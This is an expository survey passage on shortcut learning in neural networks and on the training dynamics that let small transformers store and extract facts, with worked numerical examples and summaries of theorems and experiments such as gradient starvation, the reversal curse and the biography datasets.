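In the invented set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the network starts by giving each correct label a probability of 0.5, so each photograph contributes 0.5 to the push towards learning shape, for a total of 500. Once the network has learned only the background and gives the label that matches it a probability of 0.93, the 930 majority photographs contribute 0.07 each and the 70 minority photographs 0.93 each, or about 65 from each group. The total push towards shape has then fallen from 500 to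 about 130, and half of it comes from the 70 minority photographs.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, called this effect *gradient starvation*, in a setting where frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the network's response to another at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

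$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening the first weakens the final response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur together in the same examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks, and includes a penalty on the weights. Its "features" are directions in the space of the network's gradients and need not match anything a person would call shape or background.

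Their simplest demonstration used points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

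Pezeshki and colleagues provided better evidence by intervening on the gradient. They added a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4% when shown colour without digits, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had also learned the digits, as the starvation account predicts. The experiment's weaknesses are that the researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition and that a quarter of the labels were wrong, which made colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape was.

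### A linear shortcut and an XOR core feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar combine both effects in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which follows a non-linear network through a whole training run. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 when they differ. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the share of minority examples. The other coordinates are random.

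The network has two layers with ReLU units, and both layers are trained with cross-entropy loss. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so there is no fixed training set to memorise.

Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ carries any information about the label by itself, because only their product matters. The spurious coordinate $x_3$ is informative alone. A hidden unit therefore receives a push towards $x_3$ even if it has no weight on it yet, whereas the push towards the XOR direction is proportional to the small weight that the unit happens to have there already. Let $\theta$ be the size of each unit's initial weights and $\eta$ the step size. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the early growth per step is

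$$\Delta |w_{sp}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{sp}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta |w_{core}| \lesssim \eta\,(|w_{core}| + \theta/\sqrt{d}).$$

Both weights can grow exponentially, but the second term gives the spurious one a head start of about $\sqrt{d}$.

Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second, this spurious weight grows exponentially until the network predicts $x_3$ for almost every input. This takes on the order of $(\log\log d)/\eta$ steps, a small part of a run that lasts up to about $(\log d)/\eta$. In the long final phase, $y$ times the score is about $+\gamma$ on majority examples and $-\gamma$ on minority examples, where $\gamma$ grows with the square of the spurious weight. The spurious weight grows more slowly but does not shrink, and a factor of $e^{-\gamma}$ suppresses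 growth in the XOR direction.

Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer network trained with SGD learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar later proved that when there is a shortcut and $d$ is large, at least this much training leaves accuracy near 100% on the majority and near zero on the minority.

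The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority share has to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. If it stays constant, errors on the minority eventually push the spurious weight down again. In simulations with 100 coordinates, ten hidden units and a large enough minority, the spurious weight rose and then fell, and several units learned the XOR direction around step 500. Each unit ended with a large weight on one feature and a small weight on the other. With the larger minority shares, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but some units still encoded the shortcut.

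For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed only an idealised single unit. Its spurious contribution to the score settles at $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the same log-odds that set the limit in the two-weight linear classifier. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the starved gradient again. At $\lambda = 0.07$ it is 0.13, which corresponds to the 130 units left from the 1,000 photographs. If the core weight starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times for it to overtake the spurious weight:

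| Minority share | Growth rate of core weight | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

In this idealised case, then, having few minority examples delays learning of the core feature but does not prevent it. The theory covers only two-layer networks, binary inputs and one feature of each kind, and a proof for whole networks is still missing. But experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already shown much the same pattern. Simpler or stronger spurious features slowed learning of the core feature, separate subnetworks formed for the two, and the network retained the spurious feature even after fully learning the core one. The experiments also showed that the two learning phases can overlap, so a network does not always finish learning the shortcut before it starts learning the core feature.

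### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study the classifier that training converges to rather than how fast it converges. For a linear classifier on separable data, this is the max-margin classifier. In their data, the core feature equals the label, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and every example has its own random noise. The spurious feature is also $B$ times as large as the core feature, so a small weight on it has a large effect.

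As in the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, this classifier can use the spurious feature and memorise only the minority. Puli and colleagues proved that the spurious feature contributes more to the score than the core feature does if the minority is below 10%, the noise has enough coordinates and $B$ is large enough. Unlike the linear results of Sagawa and colleagues, this result needs neither a noisy core feature nor more weights than examples. In a test with 1,000 examples, 300 coordinates and $B = 10$, the training loss fell to about a billionth. After 50,000 passes through the data, accuracy was still below chance on a test set in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

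They then proved that, if there are more training examples than coordinates, a classifier with the same margin ($y$ times the score) on every example must put all its weight on the core feature. This suggests that shortcut learning happens because a classifier can have much larger margins on some examples than on others.

The margin account is hard to reconcile with simplicity bias. In the data of Shah and colleagues, a boundary that used all the features would lie much further from the training points than one that used only the simplest feature, yet their networks learned the one that used only the simplest. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the two are compatible because the theorems on deep networks concern margins in the space of hidden features, and a margin can be large there but small in the input space. If so, the margin argument can explain how a network weighs the features it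 has built, but it does not predict which ones it builds.

### Predictivity and availability

In 2024 Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, which is how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network learns it. A network can rely on a shortcut instead of a more predictive feature if the shortcut is more available, as happened with the 95% linear feature and the perfectly predictive alternatives.

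Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, devised measures for real images. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix $K$ that records, for every pair of training examples, how much a gradient step on one changes the output for the other. Let $y$ list the true labels of $n$ examples and $g$ the labels (+1 or −1) that a feature alone would assign. Then

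$$\text{predictivity} = \frac{y^\top g}{n}, \qquad \text{availability} = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. In the invented photographs, shape has a predictivity of 1 and background 0.86. Availability is high when $g$ lines up with the leading eigenvectors of $K$, the patterns of labels that the network learns fastest. With squared error and a very wide network, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$.

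For linear networks and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues proved that directions belonging to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, if the cluster means are of similar length. A majority group, such as cows on grass, therefore shapes the network's output sooner than a minority group. Its influence can also persist. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the final weight on a cluster's direction under squared error has the size

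$$w = \frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ the length of its mean and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take $m = 1$ and shares of 0.45 and 0.05. With no variance both weights are 1, so counts make no difference. With a variance of 0.5 they are 0.47 and 0.09. The variance enters the formula just as a penalty on the squared weights would, which fits the finding of Bombari and Mondelli that such a penalty brings back reliance on the spurious feature.

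This result limits what equal margins can achieve. Lim and colleagues proved that a very strong penalty on output scores turns the cross-entropy solution into the squared-error one, which still favours the larger clusters. This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires exactly equal margins. Such margins are generally impossible with noisy clusters when there are more examples than coordinates. A preference for large margins is one cause of shortcut learning, but removing it does not remove the effect of unequal counts.

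The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. For each dataset, they inspected the network's test predictions and wrote down by hand the "shortcut label" it seemed to follow. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. They also matched the test predictions better, but this was bound to happen because the researchers had based them on those predictions. A more convincing test would calculate availability first and predict the shortcut from it. An experiment with digits comes closer, since enlarging a coloured patch in the corner from one pixel to 7 × 7 raised the availability of the patch label.

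Availability also does not fully predict a feature's influence on the trained network. In the linear theory, a cluster with a short mean has a smaller eigenvalue, so the network learns it more slowly, but it can have more influence after training.

### Batch size and noise

The theories so far mostly leave out batch size, the number of examples used in each gradient step. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that it can decide the outcome. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, training a core subnetwork or training a shortcut subnetwork. A player's payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. The more successful strategy gains players, and a few players switch at random.

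Li and colleagues model training as a game in which the training examples are players and each player's strategy is to use either the shortcut or the core feature. A strategy works better when more players in the same update use it. If each update uses the whole dataset and most players start with the shortcut, a player gains nothing by switching alone, and Li and colleagues proved that every player ends up using the shortcut. Small random batches sometimes contain mostly players that use the core feature, and they proved that training with such batches leads every player to use the core feature.

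The model assumes a great deal, including that separate subnetworks already exist and that the angles between gradients are fixed. Its experiment on coloured digits gives moderate support. The gradients of individual examples grouped by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy rose only from 97.10% to 98.06%, and the test data had the usual pairing of colour and label, so the rise is weak evidence of less reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, as expected if noise helps the network memorise minority examples.

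*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* proves that, in linear models, gradient descent on random batches suppresses spurious features, and it reports the same effect in deep networks on several benchmarks. The effect is stronger with smaller batches and larger steps. Full-batch gradient descent does not have this effect and may increase reliance on spurious features.

The XOR theorem does not conflict with this, because it assumes very large batches; the simulations used 5,000 examples per step for inputs of 100 coordinates. The results of Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that small batches lead networks to learn the core feature fully. They searched over batch size, step size and two other settings, and their best networks still relied on the 95% feature. Small batches probably reduce reliance on a shortcut without reliably eliminating it.

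### Whether longer training removes the shortcut

In the linear theory, the influence of unequal counts fades only as $1/\ln t$. In neural networks, how this influence changes seems to depend on what happens to the minority examples.

If there are no minority examples, as in the crescents or the stacked images, the shortcut fits all the training data and leaves no errors for further training to correct. If the minority examples are a fixed set and the inputs contain enough noise, the network can memorise them. The loss then goes to zero while the network still relies on the shortcut, as it did over 50,000 training passes in Puli and colleagues' work. If new minority examples keep arriving, as in the XOR simulations, memorising earlier ones does not help, and the core feature can catch up with the shortcut.

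These cases come from different models, so the comparison is not controlled. But the simulation by Bayat and colleagues varied only the noise in the inputs, and the shortcut survived longer training only when there was noise. Ordinary training is closer to the unfavourable case, because it makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset with a network large enough to memorise much of it.

Although the XOR simulations ended with both groups correctly classified, some units still responded to the spurious feature $x_3$. Such a network would pass a worst-group accuracy test at the feature strengths used in training, but a stronger spurious feature could change its answers.

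## Theory of small transformers: token associations and question-answer training

In text, the core feature is often a rare token and the spurious features are common ones. For example, if a question asks where a little-known chemist was born, only her name determines the answer, and it may occur a handful of times in the training data. The words "where" and "born" occur in thousands of other questions with other answers.

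### The first gradient step on token counts

The simplest text classifier counts tokens. Let $c_i(x)$ be the number of times token $x$ occurs in sequence $i$, and let $W_{xy}$ be the weight from token $x$ to label $y$. The score of a label is the sum of $c_i(x)W_{xy}$ over all tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i(y)$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With cross-entropy loss on $n$ sequences, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to

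$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{xy}} = \frac1n\sum_i c_i(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]-p_i(y)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]$ is 1 if $y$ is the correct label of sequence $i$ and 0 otherwise. If all weights start at zero, each of $C$ labels has a probability of $1/C$, so the first push is

$$\frac1n\left(N(x,y)-\frac{N(x)}{C}\right).$$

Here $N(x,y)$ counts the occurrences of $x$ in sequences with label $y$, and $N(x)$ counts all its occurrences. When the labels are equally common, $N(x)/C$ is the value of $N(x,y)$ expected by chance. The weight from a token to a label therefore grows with the number of times they co-occur beyond the number expected by chance.

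In an example with 100 training sequences, 50 have label A and 50 have label B. Each sequence has its own subject token, which determines the label. A filler token also occurs once in 40 of the A sequences and in 10 of the B sequences. The filler's first push towards A is (40 − 25)/100 = 0.15, while the subject token of an A sequence gets a push of (1 − 0.5)/100 = 0.005. After one step, the classifier mislabels the ten B sequences that contain the filler, because the filler's push towards A is 30 times as large as each subject token's push towards B. If the filler had occurred equally often with both labels, it would have received no push, however common it was.

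Later training steps correct the ten errors mostly by raising the weights of those ten subject tokens. In the max-margin classifier, which training approaches in the long run, the filler still favours A with a weight of 0.59, on a scale where a subject token that never appeared with the filler has a weight of 1. The classifier therefore gives label A to a new subject that appears with the filler. If a training sequence has label B and no filler, adding the filler once leaves the predicted label at B, but adding it twice changes it to A.

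This resembles the memorisation of minority examples that Sagawa and colleagues describe, except that here the memorised token is the core feature. A model generally can't infer one person's birthplace from another's, so it has to store each fact under its subject.

A transformer, the network behind most language models, replaces the counts with *attention*. It computes a score for each token in the input, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to average the tokens' vectors. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, usually processes the result. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derive the gradient of the MLP weights in a simplified transformer. Like the formula above, this gradient multiplies the error on each output token by the input, but the input now depends on attention. A common token can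 therefore lose influence if the model learns to give it little attention.

### Associations that run one way

A language model trained on "Tom is the parent of John" often cannot complete "John is the child of". In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain this by noting that raising the weight from one token to another does not raise the weight in the opposite direction.

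Their simplest model takes one token $x$ and gives each possible next token $y$ the score $x^\top\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. If every token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score is the entry in $x$'s row and $y$'s column. Training on "$x$, then $y$" raises that entry and lowers the others in $x$'s row. It doesn't change $y$'s row, which determines what the model predicts after $y$.

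The training data in their analysis contained plenty of evidence that the two directions go together. For every pair of an author and a book except one, the model saw both orders. It saw the remaining pair only as author, then book. Let $L$ be the training loss and $L^{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the one missing reversal. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability over random token vectors of large enough dimension,

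$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the dimension is large enough. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, by the time the training loss has fallen to a millionth of its initial value, the reversal loss is still at least 87% of its own. A pretrained starting point does not help if it gives the new pairs roughly chance probabilities.

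Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to one-layer transformers under further assumptions, and their experiments with multi-layer transformers support the analysis. A loss that treated both directions the same would remove the asymmetry, but they point out that training on "John is tall" would then also teach the model "tall is John".

### Attention that settles on the question type

A model can also store a fact correctly and still answer without using it, because it attends to the wrong token. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on general text, can cause this. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) proved for a one-layer transformer, in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead the model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right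 one.

The gradient of the attention scores explains how. Suppose a question has two tokens, a subject that receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention and a question type ("where born?") that receives the rest. Let $v_s(y)$ and $v_r(y)$ be the scores that the subject and the question type would each give to answer $y$ if they had all the attention, and let $y^*$ be the correct answer. The push on the subject's attention score is

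$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_y\big(\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]-p(y)\big)\big(v_s(y)-v_r(y)\big).$$

Attention therefore moves towards whichever token does more to correct the current error.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are cities. The question type gives every city a score of 3, and attention starts evenly divided between the subject and the question type. If the model has stored the fact well and the subject gives the right city a score of 5, the push on the subject's attention is +0.50. If the subject gives the right city a score of 1, the push is −0.47, because moving probability from arbitrary words to cities in general reduces the loss more than the weak memory does.

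Many questions share the weights that control how much attention the model gives to the subject and to the question type, so fine-tuning on obscure people can create an *attention imbalance* that also harms answers about famous ones. The model needs the question type, but the question type alone does not determine the answer. A model that relies only on it has learned a shortcut, and it gives common birthplaces no matter who the question is about.

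### Links between facts and implications

So far, small transformers seem to learn little beyond the exact associations in their training data, but language models can also infer new ones. A model that learns during fine-tuning that Raul lives in Paris may complete "Raul speaks" with "French", even though it never saw that sentence. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this out-of-context reasoning in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, and argue that the same mechanism produces false inferences when two facts occur together but are otherwise unrelated. If the other Parisians in the data code in Java, the model may infer that Raul does too.

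Their explanation depends on how training fills gaps in a matrix of weights. Suppose the data contain both facts about Alice but only Raul's city:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 1 |
| **Raul** | 1 | ? |

The value of the missing entry depends on which measure of the matrix's size is minimized. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is smallest when the entry is 0. The nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, tends to be smaller when the rows are multiples of one another. Its square is 5 when the missing entry is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when the entry is 1. Replacing "French" with "Java" does not change this calculation.

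Attention layers normally multiply their value and output matrices to turn an attended token into scores. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model with fixed attention, gradient descent on the two separate matrices leads towards a solution whose product has a small nuclear norm. Merging them into one matrix makes training minimise the Frobenius norm instead. The merged model can represent the same functions, but it does not learn the implication.

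Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number of subjects per city whose implication is in the training data, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number whose implication is missing. In the two-matrix solution, the correct implication for an unseen subject beats every alternative by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\right\},$$

where the requirement for training examples is a lead of 1. With one complete subject for every four incomplete ones, the guaranteed lead is 0.5. The merged model's lead over other implications is zero. In a simulation with 20 pairs of facts and implications, four subjects for each pair and only one of those four complete, both models reached zero training loss, but only the two-matrix model also reached zero test loss.

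Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on text about invented people. The models ranked the correct implication among ten candidates, where 0 is the best rank. The mean rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for cities and their actual languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for four sets of arbitrary pairings, such as countries with programming languages or sports with music. Random ordering gives a mean rank of 4.5. Half of the candidates were facts and half were implications, so a model that only distinguishes facts from implications averages 2. Some of the results for arbitrary pairings are no better than guessing, but ten of the twenty mean ranks were below 1, which is good evidence that models often learn such links. Pretraining helped with the real pairings, so their better scores do not show that fine-tuning favours causal links.

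The result is also relevant to the reversal curse, because the transformer analysis by Zhu and colleagues uses a merged matrix. Merging is unlikely to fully explain the curse, since their experiments with multi-layer transformers agree with the theory. A difference in the data probably matters more. Several people share a city and a language, so the weights learned for one person can supply those missing for another, whereas each author in the reversal data has a different book.

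### How fine-tuning on questions reaches stored facts

*Question-answer data* are training texts that pose a question and give its answer. *Knowledge extraction* means answering questions about facts that the model saw only as plain statements. In earlier experiments on synthetic biographies, training on questions about some people helped models answer questions about others. Xu and Chen try to explain this effect using a one-layer transformer with attention and an MLP.

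Their model learns from sequences of single tokens, each of which stands for a piece of a sentence:

| Stage | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | context | end of context |
| Pre-training | context, subject | relation phrase |
| Pre-training | context, subject, relation phrase | answer |
| Fine-tuning and testing | subject, question format | answer |

All relation phrases have the same meaning, like "was born in", "comes from" and "hails from". A frequent fact appears in pre-training with several randomly chosen phrases, while a rare fact appears with only one. The format token, which stands for everything in a question except the subject, first appears in fine-tuning.

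In pre-training, attention learns to filter out the context token, whose share falls to at most $1/d$ for vectors of dimension $d$. The subject and relation phrase keep comparable shares, and the MLP stores the facts. In a simpler experiment without context tokens, a transformer with no MLP finished with a training loss of 5.59, compared with a lowest possible loss of 0.80.

After pre-training, a subject token raises the scores of both its answer and the relation phrases that followed it in the training text. Given a question, the model may then continue with "was born in" instead of naming the city. Fine-tuning has to suppress these phrases, and the derivation for token counts shows how. The format token appears in every fine-tuning example, but a relation phrase is never the correct output, so the updates only lower the score that the format token gives the phrase.

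Let $|\mathcal{R}|$ be the number of relation phrases, $K$ the number of phrases per frequent fact, $N_f$ the number of frequent facts and $\beta$ the share of them used in fine-tuning. Each phrase belongs to a fraction of about $K/|\mathcal{R}|$ of the fine-tuning facts, and the model gives it a probability of about $1/K$ on each one, so the average push from the format token to the phrase is about $-1/|\mathcal{R}|$. Each answer is correct for only one fine-tuning fact, so the push from the format token to that answer is about $+1/(\beta N_f)$. With $|\mathcal{R}| = 30$ phrases and $\beta N_f = 500$ fine-tuning facts, the pushes are about $-0.033$ for a phrase and $+0.002$ for an answer.

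The larger push is also the one that carries over to facts outside the fine-tuning data, because they use the same phrases. Once the format token suppresses all of these phrases, the stored answer scores highest even for subjects that are not in that data. Xu and Chen describe this as turning the question format into a trigger for stored relation features, but in their proof the format token lowers the scores of the relation phrases rather than raising them.

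Fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to revisit every fact, but it must include facts that between them cover the relation phrases. Xu and Chen call this *relation covering*. If $\beta N_f$ is at least a constant times $|\mathcal{R}|$, and fine-tuning stops early enough, the share $\mathcal{L}_e$ of held-out questions that the model gets wrong satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_e \;\le\; |\mathcal{R}|\,e^{-\beta N_f\,(K/|\mathcal{R}|)^2/2}.$$

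The right-hand side bounds the probability that at least one phrase is insufficiently covered. With 30 phrases, five phrases per fact and 500 fine-tuning facts, the exponent is −6.94 and the bound is 0.029, so at most about 3% of the answers are wrong. With one phrase per fact, the bound is about 23, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with five phrases per fact, the bound falls below 1 only at about 245 fine-tuning facts.

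On average, each phrase appears with $\beta N_f K/|\mathcal{R}|$ fine-tuning facts. If this average is at most a constant $C<1$, at least a fraction $1-C$ of the phrases never appear with a fine-tuning fact, and the proof gives an error of at least $1-C$. For example, with ten fine-tuning facts, one phrase per fact and 30 phrases, at least two thirds of the held-out answers are wrong.

Xu and Chen offer this failure as a simplified mechanism for hallucination, the confident production of false information. The comparison is loose because the wrong output in the proof is a relation phrase. A model that answers a question about someone's birthplace with "hails from" has failed to retrieve the birthplace, but it hasn't stated a false one.

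Too much fine-tuning creates a different problem, closer to an ordinary shortcut. The format token's weight towards the answers in the fine-tuning data increases slightly with training, and these increases accumulate. After enough steps, its weight towards one of these answers can become comparable to a subject's weight towards its own answer. The model may then answer a new question with an answer it memorised during fine-tuning. In the theory, the number of steps at which this can happen grows with $\beta N_f/|\mathcal{R}|$, so a larger fine-tuning set delays it. Xu and Chen also find in simulations that accuracy falls after many steps, and they recommend stopping early.

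#### Evidence from larger models

The predicted trends also appear in GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer. When Xu and Chen trained it on the same synthetic sequences, accuracy on held-out questions rose with the number of phrases per fact and the number of fine-tuning facts, and fell as the total number of phrases grew. The first two trends appeared again when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on sentences about films and their directors.

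They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an existing language model, on questions about capitals. Fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views gave 26.4% exact matches on the test questions, compared with 20.9% for places with few. Page views are only a rough proxy for the number of phrasings in the pretraining text. The result also fits the account of Ghosal and colleagues, in which poorly stored facts shift attention away from the subject, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

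The theorem requires far more data for low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts each update to a simple pattern. For an MLP with $m$ neurons per output, it requires at least a constant times $m|\mathcal{R}|^2$ facts. Xu and Chen suspect that this requirement is an artefact of the proof. In their experiment with 30 phrases, the accuracies of low-rank and full fine-tuning differed by at most one percentage point at every data size.

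#### What the model leaves out

Xu and Chen's transformer has one layer, ignores word order and keeps the second layer of its MLP fixed. All token vectors are perpendicular to one another, so similar names cannot interfere with each other, and the vectors' dimension must be very large relative to the number of facts. Training has three stages with chosen step sizes.

The restriction to a single relation matters most for question answering, because each subject then has exactly one answer and the question format never has to show whether the question is about a birthplace or an employer. Xu and Chen expect the analysis to extend to several relations, but they do not carry it out. Their theorem also applies only to fine-tuning after pre-training, not to *mixed training*, in which a model learns from plain statements and question-answer data together.

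### Demonstration prompts and single sentences

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, ask which training format makes a transformer learn the task instead of the particular words in its examples. They compare three:

- **Word-label prompts** list pairs of words and end with an unanswered one, as in "Japan Tokyo France Paris China". The correct output is "Beijing".
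- **Question-answer prompts** have the same structure, but each item is a whole question. Several answered questions come before an unanswered one.
- **Single question-answer sentences** contain one question, with a token that names the task (such as "capital"), and its answer. There are no worked examples.

At test time, the model always receives one of the first two kinds of prompt. *In-context learning* means answering from examples in a prompt without changing the weights.

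In Bu and colleagues' data model, each task $k$ has a vector $a_k$, which represents something like "capital of". The sign of a second vector, $b_k$, distinguishes words within the task, such as Japan from China. They call $b_k$ a low-level feature, although it carries meaning, unlike a surface property such as punctuation. A query word is $0.1a_k \pm b_k$, and its answer is $a_k \pm b_k$ with the same sign, so the model can get the answer by adding the task vector to the query word.

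The transformer has a *residual connection*, which adds the last input token, here the query word, directly to the attention layer's output. This connection supplies $b_k$ with the right sign, so the attention layer only needs to supply $a_k$. Anything the layer adds along $b_k$ comes from the words in the examples and is spurious for the new query.

Bu and colleagues track two sets of weights in the value matrix, which transforms the tokens that receive attention. One set passes on the task vectors and the other the low-level features.

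| Training format | Task weights | Low-level weights | Error on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-label prompts | Grow | Some grow to the same order as the task weights | Stays constant (0.2 in simulation) |
| Question-answer prompts | Grow | Some grow to the same order as the task weights | Stays constant (0.2 in simulation) |
| Single question-answer sentences | Grow | Stay negligible | Goes to zero |

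The simulations used two tasks and 200 training examples. Models trained on either kind of prompt still had the constant error after 5,000 passes through the data, whereas training on single sentences eliminated it in fewer than 2,000.

The low-level weights can cause errors. Suppose training leaves the attention layer with an output of $0.73a + 0.68b$ instead of the clean task vector $a$. Adding the query word $0.1a + b$ gives $0.83a + 1.68b$, and the closest entry in the model's vocabulary is the right answer, $a + b$. Adding the query word $0.1a - b$ gives $0.83a - 0.32b$. The closest entry to that is $a$, so the model outputs the name of the task instead of the answer. If the attention layer's output were $a$, the model would answer both queries correctly.

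The model trained on single sentences can also handle words with low-level features that never occurred in training, because it does not use those features to identify the task.

#### How far the comparison goes

The signs of the examples' low-level features are drawn independently in the prompts, so any co-occurrence with the correct answer beyond chance is an accident of sampling. One of the paper's lemmas guarantees that, for some task, the number of training examples with a given sign differs from its expected value by at least half a percent, which is a quarter of an example in a dataset of 200. Such relative imbalances shrink as the dataset grows, so the effect should weaken with enough data, although the stated conditions set no upper limit on the number of examples.

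The success of single sentences depends heavily on the model's design. In this model, attention covers every token except the last, and the query word is always last in these sentences, so the value matrix never receives a low-level feature as input and cannot learn a weight for it. In a standard transformer, the last token also attends to itself, and many questions name their subject earlier ("Where was Ada Lovelace born?"). The theorem does not show that question-answer data would keep the low-level weights small in these cases.

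Other simplifications resemble those of Xu and Chen. The transformer has one layer, the concept vectors are perpendicular and fixed, and every answer is a single token. Each task distinguishes only two values of its low-level feature. Bu and colleagues say their result explains some simple recall tasks, not factual recall in general, and they do not explain how task vectors arise in the deeper layers of real models.

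Bu and colleagues note that their formula for the single-sentence format describes plain statements as well as questions. "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", for example, also contains a task word, a query word and an answer. Their theorem is therefore a reason to prefer single sentences to strings of worked examples, but not to prefer questions to statements.

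## Controlled experiments on facts: training with and without question-answer data

The theorems leave open how well mixed training works and whether questions are better than short statements. Experiments on invented facts can address both, because a model cannot have learned the answers elsewhere. Many follow Allen-Zhu and Li's design in *Physics of Language Models* (2023).

### The biography design

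Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with unique names. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, as well as the city of the employer's headquarters. A program writes six-sentence biographies, with one sentence per attribute, and picks each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic dataset, every person has one biography and the attributes always come in the same order. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the other sentences use pronouns.

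Each person also has six questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The model trains on everyone's biography but only on the questions about half of the people. The questions about the other half form the test set, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on two schedules. They trained some models on all the biographies first and then on the training questions, and others on both together ("mixed training"), with about four question entries for every biography.

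| Schedule | Biographies of each person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, then questions | One | 9.7% |
| Biographies, then questions | One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Biographies, then questions | Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Biographies, then questions | Five, in the same words, in random orders | 70% |
| Biographies, then questions | Five, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |
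| Mixed | One | 86.6% |

Even the 9.7% is mostly due to one attribute, the birth date, which always comes straight after the name. The model got 33% of birth dates right and did poorly on the other attributes. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. When a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, mixed training still reached 77.7% accuracy.

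Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, used mixed training for a different purpose and got a similar result. They trained models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 biographies. On questions about people whose question-answer pairs were left out of training, the models scored about 80% on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap with the correct answer.

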